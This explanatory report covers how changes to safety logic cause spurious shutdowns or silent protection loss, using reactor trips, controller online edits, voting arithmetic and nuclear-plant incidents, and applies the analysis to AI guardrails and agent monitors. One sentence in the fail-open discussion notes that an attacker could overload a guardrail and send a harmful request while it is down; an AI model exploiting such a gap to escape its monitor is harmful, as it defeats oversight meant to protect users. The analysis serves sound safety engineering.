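# Changing safety logic in running systems: unintended shutdowns and the isolated testing of safety monitors

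## What safety logic does and the two ways it can fail

Safety logic is the set of rules, settings and code that determines when a system takes a protective action, such as closing a valve, opening a circuit breaker or withholding an answer. It runs inside a safety monitor, which is any component that watches a system and can stop it, block part of its work or raise an alarm. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids and railways have long depended on such monitors. Companies also run them as security software on large fleets of computers, and AI developers place them around their models and call them guardrails.

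Engineers sometimes have to change safety logic, often on a live system whose interruption would have real consequences. An error in the change can shut down a system that was working properly. It can also leave the protection inactive without any outward sign, so the fault may go unnoticed until the protection is needed.

### A pressure trip on a chemical reactor

In a reactor fed with pressurized gas, an ordinary control system might hold the pressure at 3 bar by moving a control valve. If that valve sticks open, the pressure could climb past the vessel's limit of 5 bar. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a course for engineers, protects such a vessel in steps. An alarm alerts the operator at 3.5 bar. An automatic protective stop, called a trip, shuts off the flow at 3.75 bar. If that fails too, a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar.

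A safety instrumented system performs the trip at 3.75 bar. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines this as a system that uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology to detect hazardous events and respond to them, so that the equipment reaches or stays in a safe state. On this reactor, it has three pressure transmitters as sensors, a logic solver (a specialised computer that compares the readings with the limit) and a shutoff valve on the feed line as the final element. The relief valve protects the same vessel but needs no electronics, so it is not part of the safety instrumented system.

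Goteti's vessel has a single transmitter for the trip. With three, the logic solver can vote, closing the valve when any two read above 3.75 bar. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives this two-out-of-three arrangement as an example of how to tolerate random hardware faults. A single faulty transmitter can neither stop the reactor by reading high nor prevent a stop by reading low. With two transmitters, a plant can close the valve when either reads high, which is safer but causes more needless stops, or only when both do, which causes fewer needless stops but is less safe. Goteti compares four common arrangements and ranks two-out-of-three second both for safety and for avoiding needless stops.

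Voting protects against a bad reading but not against a wrong limit, because the logic solver compares all three readings with the same limit.

What the valve should do depends on the safe state, the condition in which the risk of harm is low enough. For this reactor, the safe state is to have the gas feed shut off. Stopping is not always safe, though. Lundteigen points out that some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because an interruption could let it run away; a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to keep flying to an airport. An airbag's safe state is inflated, but an airbag that inflates on an open road can make the driver lose control. Lundteigen writes that when no single state is safe in every situation, designers choose the one that suits the most critical operating mode.

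The control system and the trip both measure pressure, and one computer could do both jobs for less money. Engineers keep them separate because a control system failure is one of the events the trip is there to handle. A fully independent safety system has its own sensors, logic solver and final elements. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, calls separation a "fundamental requirement" and addresses the worry that more tightly integrated products may weaken it. Separation also makes changes easier to manage. Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, warns that when safety and non-safety functions share a program, the strictest safety requirement applies to all of it, so even a change to an ordinary function leads to costly re-testing. Some industries cannot separate the two. In railway signalling,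 for example, setting a light to green is both the normal operation and the safety function.

### Unintended shutdown and failure to act

In engineering, a demand is a real need for the protective action. On the reactor, a demand arises when the pressure actually passes 3.75 bar. If the valve closes without a demand, it causes an unintended shutdown, which engineers call a spurious trip. If there is a demand and the valve stays open, the safety monitor has failed to act. The power industry uses "misoperation" for protection that acts when it should not, acts late or does not act.

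Textbooks call a fault that closes the valve needlessly a "safe" failure and one that keeps it open a "dangerous" failure. But a "safe" failure has safety risks too. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on components and hazards while operators bring the system back. IADC Lexicon's *Spurious Failure*, a glossary entry that quotes an international technical report, notes that a spurious failure need not lead to a spurious trip. On the reactor, for example, the vote prevents a trip when only one transmitter reads too high.

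The two failures differ in how soon anyone notices them. Suppose an engineer means to enter a limit of 3.75 bar but types 2.75. The reactor runs at 3 bar, so the valve shuts at once and the operators notice. If the engineer types 37.5 instead, the reactor keeps running as before. A trip like this is needed about once a year or less, so the error can go unnoticed for a long time. If the control valve sticks before someone finds the error, the relief valve is the only automatic protection left.

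A monitor can also break outright. It fails closed if the system then stops, and it fails open if the system continues unguarded. The reactor's shutoff valve fails closed because an electrical signal holds it open, so it shuts when power is lost. Safety standards commonly require this behaviour, though Lundteigen acknowledges that a power or signal fault during normal operation will also stop production. Fail-safe design only covers faults that designers can foresee, such as a dead power supply or a lost signal. A logic solver with 37.5 bar in its memory has no such fault, because it has power, passes its self-tests and correctly runs the program it holds.

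### The same parts around an AI system

A guardrail is a safety monitor on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. One common form is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. It scores a user's request or a draft answer, and the surrounding software withholds the answer if the score passes a cutoff. Another form monitors the steps of an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and halts the agent when a step looks dangerous. Guardrails have counterparts to the sensor, logic and final element.

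Guardrails can fail in both ways too. A classifier that blocks a student's harmless chemistry question has caused an unintended shutdown of one conversation. The share of harmless requests or actions that a guardrail stops is its false block rate. A classifier that lets a dangerous answer through has failed to act. Identifying the safe state takes some thought when the system is an agent. Withholding an answer leaves the world as it was, but halting an agent halfway through moving a company's database may leave the records split between two places, and finishing the job might have been safer.

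The main limit of the parallel is that the pressure trip has an exact written specification and a guardrail does not. HSE expects a "clear, precise and unambiguous specification of the safety function" even for systems of low integrity. In Goteti's specification, the valve closes above 3.75 bar, and if the transmitter fails, a repair timer starts and the valve closes when the timer runs out. An engineer can tell from this what the valve should do at any pressure. With a guardrail, either a classifier learns its boundary from labelled examples, or a language model judges each case against a policy in ordinary prose. Even if the policy forbids help with chemical weapons, careful people will disagree about whether a particular question on pesticides counts as help. Engineers therefore test a guardrail against labels that record people's judgements, rather than against a specification as they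 do with the trip.

This is partly a matter of degree, since written specifications have gaps too. Keswick, a consultant who assesses safety systems, has seen program specifications with too little detail to determine how the system should respond to a fault. Another paragraph can fill a gap like that, but it is hard to see how one could do the same for every question a person might ask a chatbot.

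### What counts as a change

A change to safety logic can be much smaller than new code, which is why HSE counts parameter settings as software. The table gives examples for the reactor trip and for an AI guardrail.

| What changes | On the reactor trip | On an AI guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The limit moves from 3.75 to 3.6 bar | The cutoff score for blocking moves |
| Timer | The pressure must stay high for two seconds before the valve closes, where one second was enough | The monitor halts an agent after three suspicious steps, where one was enough |
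| Vote | Any one of the three transmitters can close the valve | Either of two classifiers can block, where both had to agree |
| Input mapping | The logic solver reads a transmitter from a different input channel | The classifier also receives the web pages that an agent opens |
| Version | The manufacturer's new firmware goes into the logic solver | A new classifier replaces the old one |
| Instructions | An engineer rewrites part of the program | A developer rewrites the prompt of a model that acts as judge |
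| Bypass | An operator disables one transmitter's signal during maintenance | An administrator switches off one check for one customer |

Engineers often add a timer so that a brief flicker in a reading does not stop the plant, but the delay may leave too little time to prevent an accident. The sensor, the logic solver and the valve must all finish responding within the process safety time, which is the interval between a failure in the process and the accident that follows if nothing intervenes. Keswick has found projects that never fully defined this interval and assumed that the response would be quick enough.

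A bypass is a temporary, recorded disabling of a protective function or its output. For example, before technicians apply pressure to a transmitter to test it, operators must inhibit the trip's output, or the test would stop production. The protection may be missing while the bypass lasts, and if the bypass is forgotten, the function could fail to act when it is needed. HSE therefore asks plants to authorise, record, monitor and review every override.

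Changes also differ in how many inputs they can affect. Moving the limit from 3.75 to 3.6 bar alters the outcome only for pressures between those two values, and moving the cutoff on an existing classifier alters it only for texts whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. A new classifier or a rewritten prompt can change the verdict on any text, including texts nobody considered when making the change. New firmware is the closest equivalent on the reactor, but the engineer still has the specification to check it against.

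The usual reliability calculation leaves out all of these errors. Goteti separates random failures, which come from wear and heat, from systematic failures, which come from human error in specifications, design or software and persist until someone removes the cause. A bad change counts as a systematic failure. The standard estimate of whether a trip will work on demand counts only random hardware failures, and Goteti says that no mathematical model exists for systematic ones. In his worked example, the logic solver is the most dependable of the three parts, but that result covers only its hardware and does not account for errors introduced by editing its program.

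### Why commissioning concentrates changes

During commissioning, engineers check, adjust and bring into service newly installed or modified equipment. The governing standard for process plants, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the written safety requirements, factory testing, commissioning, validation and later modification (IEC, 2016). The program typically runs on simulated signals at the factory, but on site it is connected to real transmitters and wiring, and to a process that may be noisier or slower than the designers assumed. Engineers may then need to adjust limits, timers and input assignments that seemed right in the design, just when the owner wants to start production.

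Keswick describes how earlier lapses lead to more late changes. Project teams leave the independent safety assessment until late, and it then produces surprise changes. A poorly recorded factory test can mean more testing on site, where "the pressure to complete is typically much higher". If a test fails at the factory and nobody repeats it, the system arrives on site with the fault still in it. Keswick also remarks that a gap in the program's specification is usually easier to repair than a hardware mistake. If so, late corrections will tend to be made in the logic, because a team short of time will change a line of program rather than order a new valve. His evidence is one consultant's experience of several unnamed projects, without counts, and he adds that the lapses did not necessarily produce unsafe systems. His explanation of why changes bunch together under a deadline is still convincing.

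Once the reactor is in production, engineers can wait for the next planned stop to change the logic, or they can make an online edit, which loads the change into the controller while it keeps running the process.

### Trying out a change before it can act

In an isolated test, the changed logic runs but cannot act on the live system. For example, an engineer might feed simulated pressures to a spare logic solver that is not connected to a valve, and note when it would have closed the valve.

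In shadow mode, the new logic receives the reactor's live readings and engineers record its decisions without carrying them out, while the old logic stays in control. A month of this at around 3 bar gives good evidence on whether the new logic would have stopped a healthy reactor, but almost none on whether it would act on a real demand, because in most months no demand occurs.

A staged rollout applies the change to a small part of a fleet or its traffic first, and expands only if the results meet set conditions. The new logic does act during the rollout, but at first it can harm only a few systems. The method suits a chatbot with millions of users or a company with thousands of laptops, but not a plant with one reactor, because the plant has no small group of systems to start with.

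## How a change stops a healthy system: mechanisms and arithmetic

A company with one reactor can try new logic on a spare controller or in shadow mode, but it must eventually load that logic into the controller that protects the reactor. Loading itself causes some unintended shutdowns, even when the new logic is correct. Others come from an error in the logic or its settings, or from sending a correct change to the wrong place.

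### What an online edit does

A safety controller reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs in a repeating cycle called a scan, usually many times a second. It keeps some values in memory between scans. For example, a timer stores how long the pressure has been high, and a latch uses a single bit to record a past event, such as the operator's start command. An online edit has to replace the program without corrupting that memory and without leaving the valve uncontrolled for long.

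Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application*, a guide to one family of safety controllers, divides the edit into stages. While the engineer is typing, the change is a "pending edit" and exists only in the engineering software. Once the engineer accepts it, it becomes a "test edit," and the controller runs the new logic instead of the old, which stays in memory. The engineer then makes the change permanent or cancels it. The new logic already controls the valve during a test edit, so the test is not isolated.

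Rockwell Automation's *Online Updates*, written for another product line, describes three phases. The software downloads the update, confirms that the download has no errors and that the controller will accept it, and puts it into effect. A limit of 2.75 bar typed instead of 3.75 would presumably pass the second phase, because the wrong number would still download without errors.

The valve's behavior during the switch depends on the product. According to ABB's *System 800xA Safety AC 800M High Integrity Safety Manual* (2010), the controller briefly stops running the program and holds every output at its last value. ABB limits this pause based on the controller's fault reaction time, which is the longest it may take to respond to an internal error. If the program runs at intervals no longer than that time, the limit is three times the reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the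 reactor's shutoff valve could therefore stay open for three seconds regardless of the pressure. If the pause exceeds the limit, the controller halts and its outputs go to the safe state, which closes the valve and causes an unintended shutdown.

Some products do not allow online edits, which avoids the risk that an edit will cause an unintended shutdown. Schneider Electric's *Downloading the Project* requires the engineer to stop the safety controller before loading a new program, so every program change involves a planned shutdown.

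Where online edits are possible, Rockwell Automation requires some other form of protection while they are in progress and advises engineers to keep them minor, such as changing a limit. Changing a limit does not alter the program's structure, but it can stop the plant as surely as a rewrite can.

### Lost memory and leftover memory

Suppose the operator's start command sets a latch that allows the feed valve to stay open. If an edit clears the latch, the program closes the valve even though the pressure is a healthy 3 bar.

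*Risks of Online Edits in Running Plants*, an explainer on the trade website Instrumentation Tools, warns that an edit can make timers and counters restart from zero. It also describes a fault in logic that detects a signal turning on. Such logic compares the signal's present value with its value one scan earlier, so if the edit disturbs the stored value, the program registers a change that never happened. A stop command lasting a single scan can close a valve and is hard to trace afterwards. The article gives no incidents or measurements.

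*SIMATIC S7 F/FH Systems* (2020), a Siemens programming manual for safety controllers, supports part of this account. It warns that program blocks an engineer moves during a download to a running controller may execute several times or not at all. Regrouping blocks can also make the program use outdated inputs or switch outputs to their fail-safe values. On the reactor, the fail-safe value closes the valve.

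A new block starts with no history. Siemens' block for receiving on/off signals from another controller outputs substitute values until the two controllers connect, and the default substitute is 0. Safety programs often use 0 to mean "stop", so that a broken wire counts as a stop signal. If an engineer adds the block and connects it to the trip logic in one step, the reactor could stop within a few scans. For replacing a partner controller, Siemens prescribes a slower sequence in which the engineer loads the sending block, then the receiving block, and connects the rest of the program only when the new data is available.

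Keeping old memory also carries a risk. Schneider Electric's *Online Change*, which covers the company's general-purpose controllers, warns that new code can behave differently after an online change than after a full start, because the machine keeps its state. The program may use a pointer, which stores the address of a value. If the edit changes the size of the variable at that address, the program reads a wrong value from then on, so a pressure of 3 bar could be read as any other number.

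The effect of an edit can also be delayed. Rockwell Automation notes that its controllers evaluate certain parameters only the first time an instruction runs, so a new value does nothing until someone stops and restarts the program. On the Schneider Electric controllers, an edit can instead work immediately, but the old program returns at the next restart unless the engineer also saves the change to the copy that the controller loads at start-up. In both cases the plant may run normally for months and then behave differently after a power cut, when few people would think to blame the edit.

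Manuals are good evidence that a mechanism exists, because the manufacturer knows how the controller works. They do not show how often it occurs, and manufacturers have legal reasons to warn of even remote possibilities.

### Redundant controllers that disagree

Many plants run the same program on two or three controllers and compare the results. An edit can make the copies differ for a while. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature Validation in Logix SIS* describes this happening during online firmware updates to a redundant pair. Each controller has a safety signature that identifies its exact safety program, and after the update the two signatures no longer match. The user has to validate the program on the second controller before giving it control.

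Timing can also make the copies disagree. A GE manual for the Mark VIeS safety controller lists an "application sequencing error" among the possible causes of an alarm raised when the voting controllers disagree.

Whether disagreement between controllers stops the plant depends on what the designers decided should happen when one controller drops out. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, a trade case study, describes a turbine that tripped when only one of its three voting controllers failed. An edit that disabled one controller could also stop such a turbine, even though two-out-of-three voting is supposed to tolerate a single fault.

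### Missing data

When a reading does not arrive, the safety program still needs a value to use. On ABB's input modules, the engineer chooses for each channel whether to keep the last value, which is the default, or use a preset one. If the last pressure reading was 3 bar and the program keeps that value, it will not detect a real rise in pressure. If the preset value is above the trip limit, a loose wire stops the reactor even when the pressure is normal.

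Edits create such gaps. The Rockwell Automation product interrupts its Modbus link, a common way of passing readings between devices, for less than a second during an online update. A program that trips after half a second without data could stop the plant during an otherwise successful update. Press accounts of the 2008 shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia also describe data that was lost after a software update.

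A longer communication timeout prevents these stops but slows the response to a real fault. According to ABB, to upgrade firmware online, a plant must let its digital modules tolerate at least 512 milliseconds without communication, and the setting must also suit the process safety time of the fastest function connected to them. If that function cannot tolerate that delay, the plant has to stop for firmware upgrades.

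### A wrong value, the wrong unit, a forgotten test setting

A wrong delay can also stop the reactor, though less directly than a mistyped limit. Suppose electrical noise pushes the readings above 3.75 bar for a tenth of a second a few times a day. With a one-second delay, these spikes don't close the valve. If an engineer enters "1" in a field that counts milliseconds, the first spike closes it.

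A correct trip limit may also cause a shutdown if the process is already past it when the new configuration is loaded. In *Download for SIS*, a thread on a forum for users of Emerson's controllers, Hassan asked how to load a changed logic solver without disturbing a running plant. One reply pointed out that the current state of the process might already meet the new configuration's trip condition. Another contributor avoided such downloads where the plant could not withstand a trip. These are practitioners' opinions, not data, but they suggest comparing current readings with the new limits before loading them, a precaution that takes little effort.

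A correct edit can also reach the wrong controller. A limit of 3.75 bar meant for one reactor will stop a neighbouring reactor that normally runs at 4 bar. Rockwell Automation's *Download Considerations for a Safety Project* describes a warning, based on a stored serial number, that the selected controller may be the wrong one. A hurried engineer can override the warning by ticking one box, which changes the stored number to match the controller. Siemens recommends giving each controller a different password that includes its network address, which makes it harder to download to the wrong controller out of habit.

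Test settings cause trouble both when people leave them in place and when they remove them. During commissioning, technicians "force" a signal by holding an input or output at a value set by hand. A forced input can conceal a real demand. On the ABB controller, the engineer sets a maximum number of forces for each safety program, and ABB warns that setting this maximum below the number of forces still active causes a safe shutdown. A technician who lowers the maximum to zero after commissioning could therefore stop the plant if one force is still active. Removing the force first could also stop the plant, because the program then receives the real signal, which may come from a transmitter that nobody has reconnected.

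### Too little computing time

Controllers contain a watchdog, a timer that stops the program if a scan takes too long. Suppose the program runs every 100 milliseconds and takes 60 to finish. An edit that adds 50 milliseconds of work makes it overrun, even if every line of the new logic is correct. ABB has engineers check after each download that all tasks still finish with enough margin.

Before engineers lengthen the interval between scans, Siemens has them calculate the new minimum monitoring times and, where the existing times are too short, raise and load those. If they lengthen the interval first, the watchdog may stop a healthy program because the old monitoring time is too short for the new interval.

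A second controller helps little here. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Faults* explains that both controllers of a redundant pair run the same safety program, so most program faults, including watchdog faults, occur on both in the same scan. Where a safety monitor shares processors with the service it protects, a new rule that uses a lot of processor time can bring the service down too, as a firewall rule did in 2019 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

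The software around AI guardrails can fail in similar ways. A new classifier may produce scores on a different scale, so a cutoff of 0.8 that suited the old one blocks half of all requests. The software may treat a missing score as the highest risk. A developer may apply one customer's strict policy to every customer, or leave on a test rule that blocks everything. A slower classifier may pass its tests at night but time out at the busiest hour, so the software blocks the request.

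### How much voting helps

Voting guards against some of these faults. Let λ be the rate at which one channel, such as a transmitter and its wiring, fails in the direction of a trip. With a single channel, every such failure stops the reactor, so the trip rate is λ. If either of two channels can close the valve (one-out-of-two), the rate is 2λ.

When two channels must agree, a first failure stops the system only if a second occurs before someone repairs the first. *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives the spurious trip rate. With three channels and a repair time of τ, first failures arrive at a rate of 3λ. Each of the other two channels then has a chance of about λτ of failing during the repair, so the chance that either does is about 2λτ. Multiplying the two gives 6λ²τ for two-out-of-three voting. For two-out-of-two,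 the same reasoning gives 2λ × λτ, or 2λ²τ. These approximations hold as long as λτ is far below 1.

The formulas assume that channels fail independently. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) adds a term for common-cause failures. If a share β of a channel's failures affects all the channels at once, the voted arrangements trip at an additional rate of βλ. The table uses a λ of 0.1 a year and a repair time of three days. The last column also uses a β of 5%.

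| Voting | Approximate rate | Trips a year | Average time between trips | Trips a year with common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λ | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | 2λ | 0.2 | 5 years | about 0.2 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2λ²τ | 0.00016 | 6,100 years | 0.0051 |
| Two-out-of-three | 6λ²τ | 0.00049 | 2,000 years | 0.0054 |

Two-out-of-three voting cuts the trip rate two-hundredfold if only independent failures are counted, but only about eighteenfold when common causes are included. Nearly all the remaining trips come from the common-cause term, βλ. Ye therefore uses βλ alone as the formula for every arrangement that needs two or more channels, because independent double failures are so rare.

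The repair time is also questionable. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, an oil refining magazine, gives an example in which two-out-of-three voting, with λ at 0.01 a year, produces 0.0003 trips a year. With a repair time of three days, the formula above would give about one-sixtieth of that. PTQ's formulas assume that a failed channel goes unnoticed until the next scheduled test, and its figures are consistent with yearly tests, which leave a fault in place for half a year on average.

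An edit can introduce such a hidden fault. Suppose an engineer connects one of the three transmitters to the wrong input, so that its channel permanently votes for a trip. The reactor keeps running, but a trip vote from either of the other two channels is now enough to stop it. With the table's figures, the expected time to the next false trip drops from 2,000 years to five. An alarm on a disagreeing channel is therefore worth investigating even when the vote has kept the reactor running.

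### Why voting does not catch a bad edit

Voting does not protect against an error that all the channels share, such as the mistyped limit of 2.75 bar. In Ye's formula, this corresponds to a β of 1, so the term for independent failures disappears and the trip rate equals the fault rate, as it would with a single channel.

The rate of such faults depends on how often people make changes and how careful they are. Suppose engineers make four online edits a year and one in 200 contains an error that stops the plant. That adds 0.02 trips a year, forty times the table's rate for independent failures under two-out-of-three voting. Both inputs are invented for illustration, but even one bad edit in 2,000 would add trips at four times the table's rate.

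Channels can also respond to the same misleading input. Lundteigen and Rausand count "false demands", such as reflected sunlight triggering a fire detector, separately from equipment failures. They also include demands that are real but unintended, such as a flame from welding. Three detectors pointed at the same corner may all respond. Similarly, two AI classifiers trained on the same labels may both flag the same harmless chemistry question, so requiring both to flag a question before blocking it prevents fewer false blocks than multiplying their separate error rates would suggest.

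Separately written programs would help with coding mistakes, since two teams will not always make the same one, but they would not help if both teams worked from a specification with 2.75 in it.

### When a stricter trip is worth having

Engineers may accept more unintended shutdowns in return for fewer failures to act. The exchange is worthwhile only if the harm it averts exceeds the harm it adds. Let D be the number of real demands a year, Δp the reduction in the chance of failing to act on one of them, and H the harm when the trip does fail. On the other side, let ΔS be the number of added shutdowns a year, C the cost of each, and r the chance that a restart leads to an accident as bad as H. The stricter trip pays if

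D × Δp × H > ΔS × (C + r × H)

PTQ gives example figures, though the magazine warns against using its formulas in a real safety calculation. Moving from two-out-of-three to one-out-of-two voting lowers the chance of failing on demand from 0.0004 to 0.00013 but raises the rate of false trips from 0.0003 to 0.02 a year. If there is one demand a year and restarts are harmless, the change is worthwhile when an accident is more than about 73 times as bad as a shutdown. With one demand in ten years, the ratio has to exceed 730. A burst vessel that could kill people may well exceed both thresholds, while a failure that would only ruin a batch probably exceeds neither.

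If more than one restart in 73 caused an accident of the same severity, the stricter vote would cause more accidents than it prevented and would be the worse choice however large H became. Restarts are surely safer than that at most plants. But with one demand in ten years, the break-even point is one accident in 730 restarts, and an owner would need good records to be confident that the plant's rate was lower.

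Ye argues that frequent false trips erode operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the function, temporarily or permanently. One day of bypass a year adds about 0.0027 to the average probability of failure on demand, ten times the reduction gained from the stricter vote.

The same inequality applies to the cutoff of an AI guardrail. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, nearly all harmless, and a new cutoff raises the false block rate by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 10,000 wrongly refused requests a day. If the new cutoff also stops ten more harmful answers a day, it is justified only if preventing one such answer matters more than avoiding 1,000 needless refusals. Many people would accept that trade for answers about nerve agents, but few would for swearing. The calculation also leaves out fairness, because the users who are refused are seldom the people whom a harmful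 answer would hurt.

### False stops over many steps

A monitor that checks every step of an agent's task has many chances to halt it by mistake. If the monitor falsely halts 0.1% of steps, and the steps are independent, a healthy task of 500 steps has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of finishing without a false halt. The monitor therefore halts about 39% of such tasks. Reducing that to 1% would require a false halt rate of about one step in 50,000.

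A delay helps, as it does on the reactor. If the monitor halts the agent only after three suspicious steps in the same task, the chance of a false halt over 500 independent steps falls to about 1.4%. The drawback is that a dangerous agent can take two suspicious steps without being stopped. If the agent is deleting files, the first step may already do unacceptable damage.

But steps in a task are seldom independent. An agent that reads security logs may encounter alarming words at every step, while one that books travel encounters none. Suppose the false stop rate is 1% per step in a tenth of tasks and zero in the rest. The average is still 0.1% per step, but the monitor now halts only about 10% of tasks. These include almost all the tasks in the affected tenth, and waiting for a third suspicious step rescues few of them. The average rate per step therefore does not determine how many tasks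 a monitor will halt, or whose.

### The cost of failing closed

A guardrail that fails closed also makes the service depend on it. If the guardrail and the chatbot are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time. The expected outage grows from just under nine hours a year to about seventeen and a half. With five equally reliable guardrails in a row in front of the chatbot, it would be about 52 hours.

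Whether failures are independent makes little difference to the result for a single guardrail. The figure would still be 99.8% if the chatbot and the guardrail never broke down at the same moment, and 99.9% if they always did. The calculation also assumes that adding the guardrail leaves the chatbot's reliability unchanged, which is untrue if the two compete for the same processors.

Failing open would keep the service at 99.9% availability but leave it unguarded for nearly nine hours a year. At 10 million requests a day, an average of about 10,000 a day would go unchecked, arriving in bursts. The risk is greater than this average if an attacker can make the guardrail fail, for example by flooding it with long inputs, and then send a harmful request while it is down.

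### What a quiet trial shows

If new logic runs in shadow mode for 30 days and would have caused no false stops, its daily chance of a false stop could still be well above zero, because the result may be luck.

Let p be the chance of at least one false stop on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance of n quiet days in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

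p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 days, the bound is about 9.5% a day, so a system that runs for a month without a false stop could still average one every ten or eleven days. A 26-day shadow trial of an AI guardrail could not bring the bound below about 11% a day, even if nothing went wrong.

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes a trial twice as long. A bound of 1% a day needs 299 quiet days and still allows for three or four false stops a year. The engineers would need about 1,092 quiet days, or three years, to show with the same confidence that the daily chance is no higher than one in 365. Few commissioning schedules allow that long, and no trial of practical length could confirm the once-in-2,000-years figure that the formula gives for independent hardware faults.

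These calculations assume that each day is independent and representative, which may not be true. Thirty days at a steady 3 bar provide little more than one observation of steady running, and none of start-up or winter conditions. If an end-of-month job triggers the false stop, a three-month trial has only three chances to reveal it. Even if none occurs, the upper bound on the probability of a false stop at each month-end is 63%. Adding machines does not necessarily help. If the same document sets off the monitor on every laptop, running a thousand laptops for one day does not provide a thousand independent days of evidence.

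The count of quiet days also has to restart whenever the logic changes, because the earlier days were recorded under a different program. During commissioning, when the logic changes every few days, the count may never grow large.

Choosing the observation window after seeing the results also invalidates the calculation. If the true rate of false stops is 5% a day, about one 30-day period in five will have none by chance. A team that restarts the clock after every false stop will eventually record a month without one, even if it fixes nothing.

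Finally, shadow running does not test the switchover to the new logic. A cleared latch, an overlong pause or a new block that outputs 0 can stop the plant when the new logic loads, and quiet days of shadow running beforehand do not affect that risk.

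## Incident reports from plants and reactors

Manuals and calculations can show that a change to safety logic could shut down a healthy plant. Incident reports are evidence of what has happened, and they include details a manual would omit, such as which copy of a program a technician was carrying. They also correct some popular accounts. In two of the best-known cases, nobody has shown that a change to safety logic was involved.

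### A software update that cut off the water

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, traced the event to a software update on a business-network computer that monitored chemical data from a control system. When the computer restarted after the update, it reset the data on the control system too. In Krebs's account, the safety systems then treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water, and the reactor was down for 48 hours.

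The water level in the reactor really was falling, according to the notice that the plant filed with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about two and a half hours after the shutdown. This contradicts the account that the reactor was healthy and the low water existed only in the data. The notice, which appears in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), reports that the reactor had lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what boils off as steam. When the level fell to 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark, the protection system scrammed the reactor, driving the control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Two emergency systems started pumping at 35 inches below zero and restored the level after it reached a low of about 60 inches below zero. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest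 point.

The water really was low, so the protection was responding to a real demand, and shutting down was correct. The notice is better evidence of this than the press account because it comes from plant staff on the same afternoon and gives the water level at each stage. It does not confirm that the software update stopped the feedwater, because staff were still investigating the cause.

Control Global, a trade magazine for process automation, offers a likely explanation. The engineer was testing a software change on the server that collected chemistry data. He did not realize that the vendor's software automatically synchronizes values between connected computers running it. His new values spread to a PC that controlled the condensate demineralizer, and from there to the demineralizer's controller. A condensate demineralizer purifies water on its way from the turbine's condenser back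 to the reactor. If the wrong values made its valves close, the reactor would lose feedwater, as the notice describes.

So nobody had changed the safety logic, and the shutdown was not a spurious trip. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant whom Krebs interviewed, estimated that an unplanned nuclear shutdown costs about $1 million a day in replacement power, which would make the cost of this one about $2 million.

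Testing the update on a disconnected copy of the server would probably have missed the fault, because the copy would have had nothing to synchronize with. To see the values arrive, the engineer needed a second computer running the demineralizer's control software, with a spare controller attached. Isolation makes a test safe, but it can also remove the connection through which the harm would travel. Company technicians already knew that some of the business and control computers could communicate in both directions but had not yet corrected the problem. After the shutdown, the plant physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

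A report to the NRC on another shutdown of the same reactor describes a similar sequence that didn't involve a network. During a refueling outage, workers incorrectly set up the temperature control for a cooling system. The turbine later shed load faster than operators could reduce the reactor's power by hand, so the reactor's pressure rose to its trip limit and the reactor scrammed. The trip logic was responding to a real rise in pressure, so tests with simulated pressures would have shown it working correctly both before and after the outage. The relevant check was calibrating the cooling control, which the plant did afterwards.

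### A stop signal waiting behind a bypass

In March 1988, technicians at Hatch Unit 2 altered the safety logic during a routine test, and the reactor scrammed within about a minute. According to their report to the NRC, the logic includes a signal that scrams the reactor when the turbine's control valves close quickly. The reactor does not need this protection below 30% of rated power, so a bypass suppresses the signal. The technicians opened electrical links to remove the bypass. The turbine was already tripped and the signal had been present the whole time, so removing the bypass allowed it to scram the reactor. Staff reset the scram 19 minutes later.

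Users of Emerson's controllers warned of the same problem when loading a new configuration into a running plant. A technician could have found the pending signal without simulating the logic, by checking its present inputs with a meter before opening the links.

The written procedure was at fault in another case at the same unit. Southern Nuclear's *Inadequate Procedure Results in RPS Actuation* (2000) reports that a high water level in the scram discharge volume, which receives the water that control rods displace as they enter the core, triggered the reactor protection system. Like an error in a program, an inadequate procedure reproduces the fault every time a careful technician follows it exactly.

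A shutdown can also come long after an edit. Shahiiee (2008), an engineer posting on Siemens' support forum, reported turning off a redundant safety controller's safety mode on a Thursday, downloading some fairly minor changes and turning safety mode back on at 5:30. The edit appeared to work until 5:30 on Friday, when a self-test block shut down the safety program, causing "total chaos for my system". Shahiiee suspected that the edit had triggered a check that runs 24 hours later.

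The account is unverified, and the cause remains uncertain. Another forum member posted an explanation based on the controller's log, but Shahiiee investigated further and reported no result. The engineer had also loaded changes the same way many times without trouble. The matching clock times make a link to the edit plausible, though an existing fault in the controller could have had the same effect if the self-test ran daily. If the suspicion was right, engineers could have found the problem by running the same edit on a spare controller for more than a day, but a test that ended on Thursday evening would have missed it.

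### Protection that went missing

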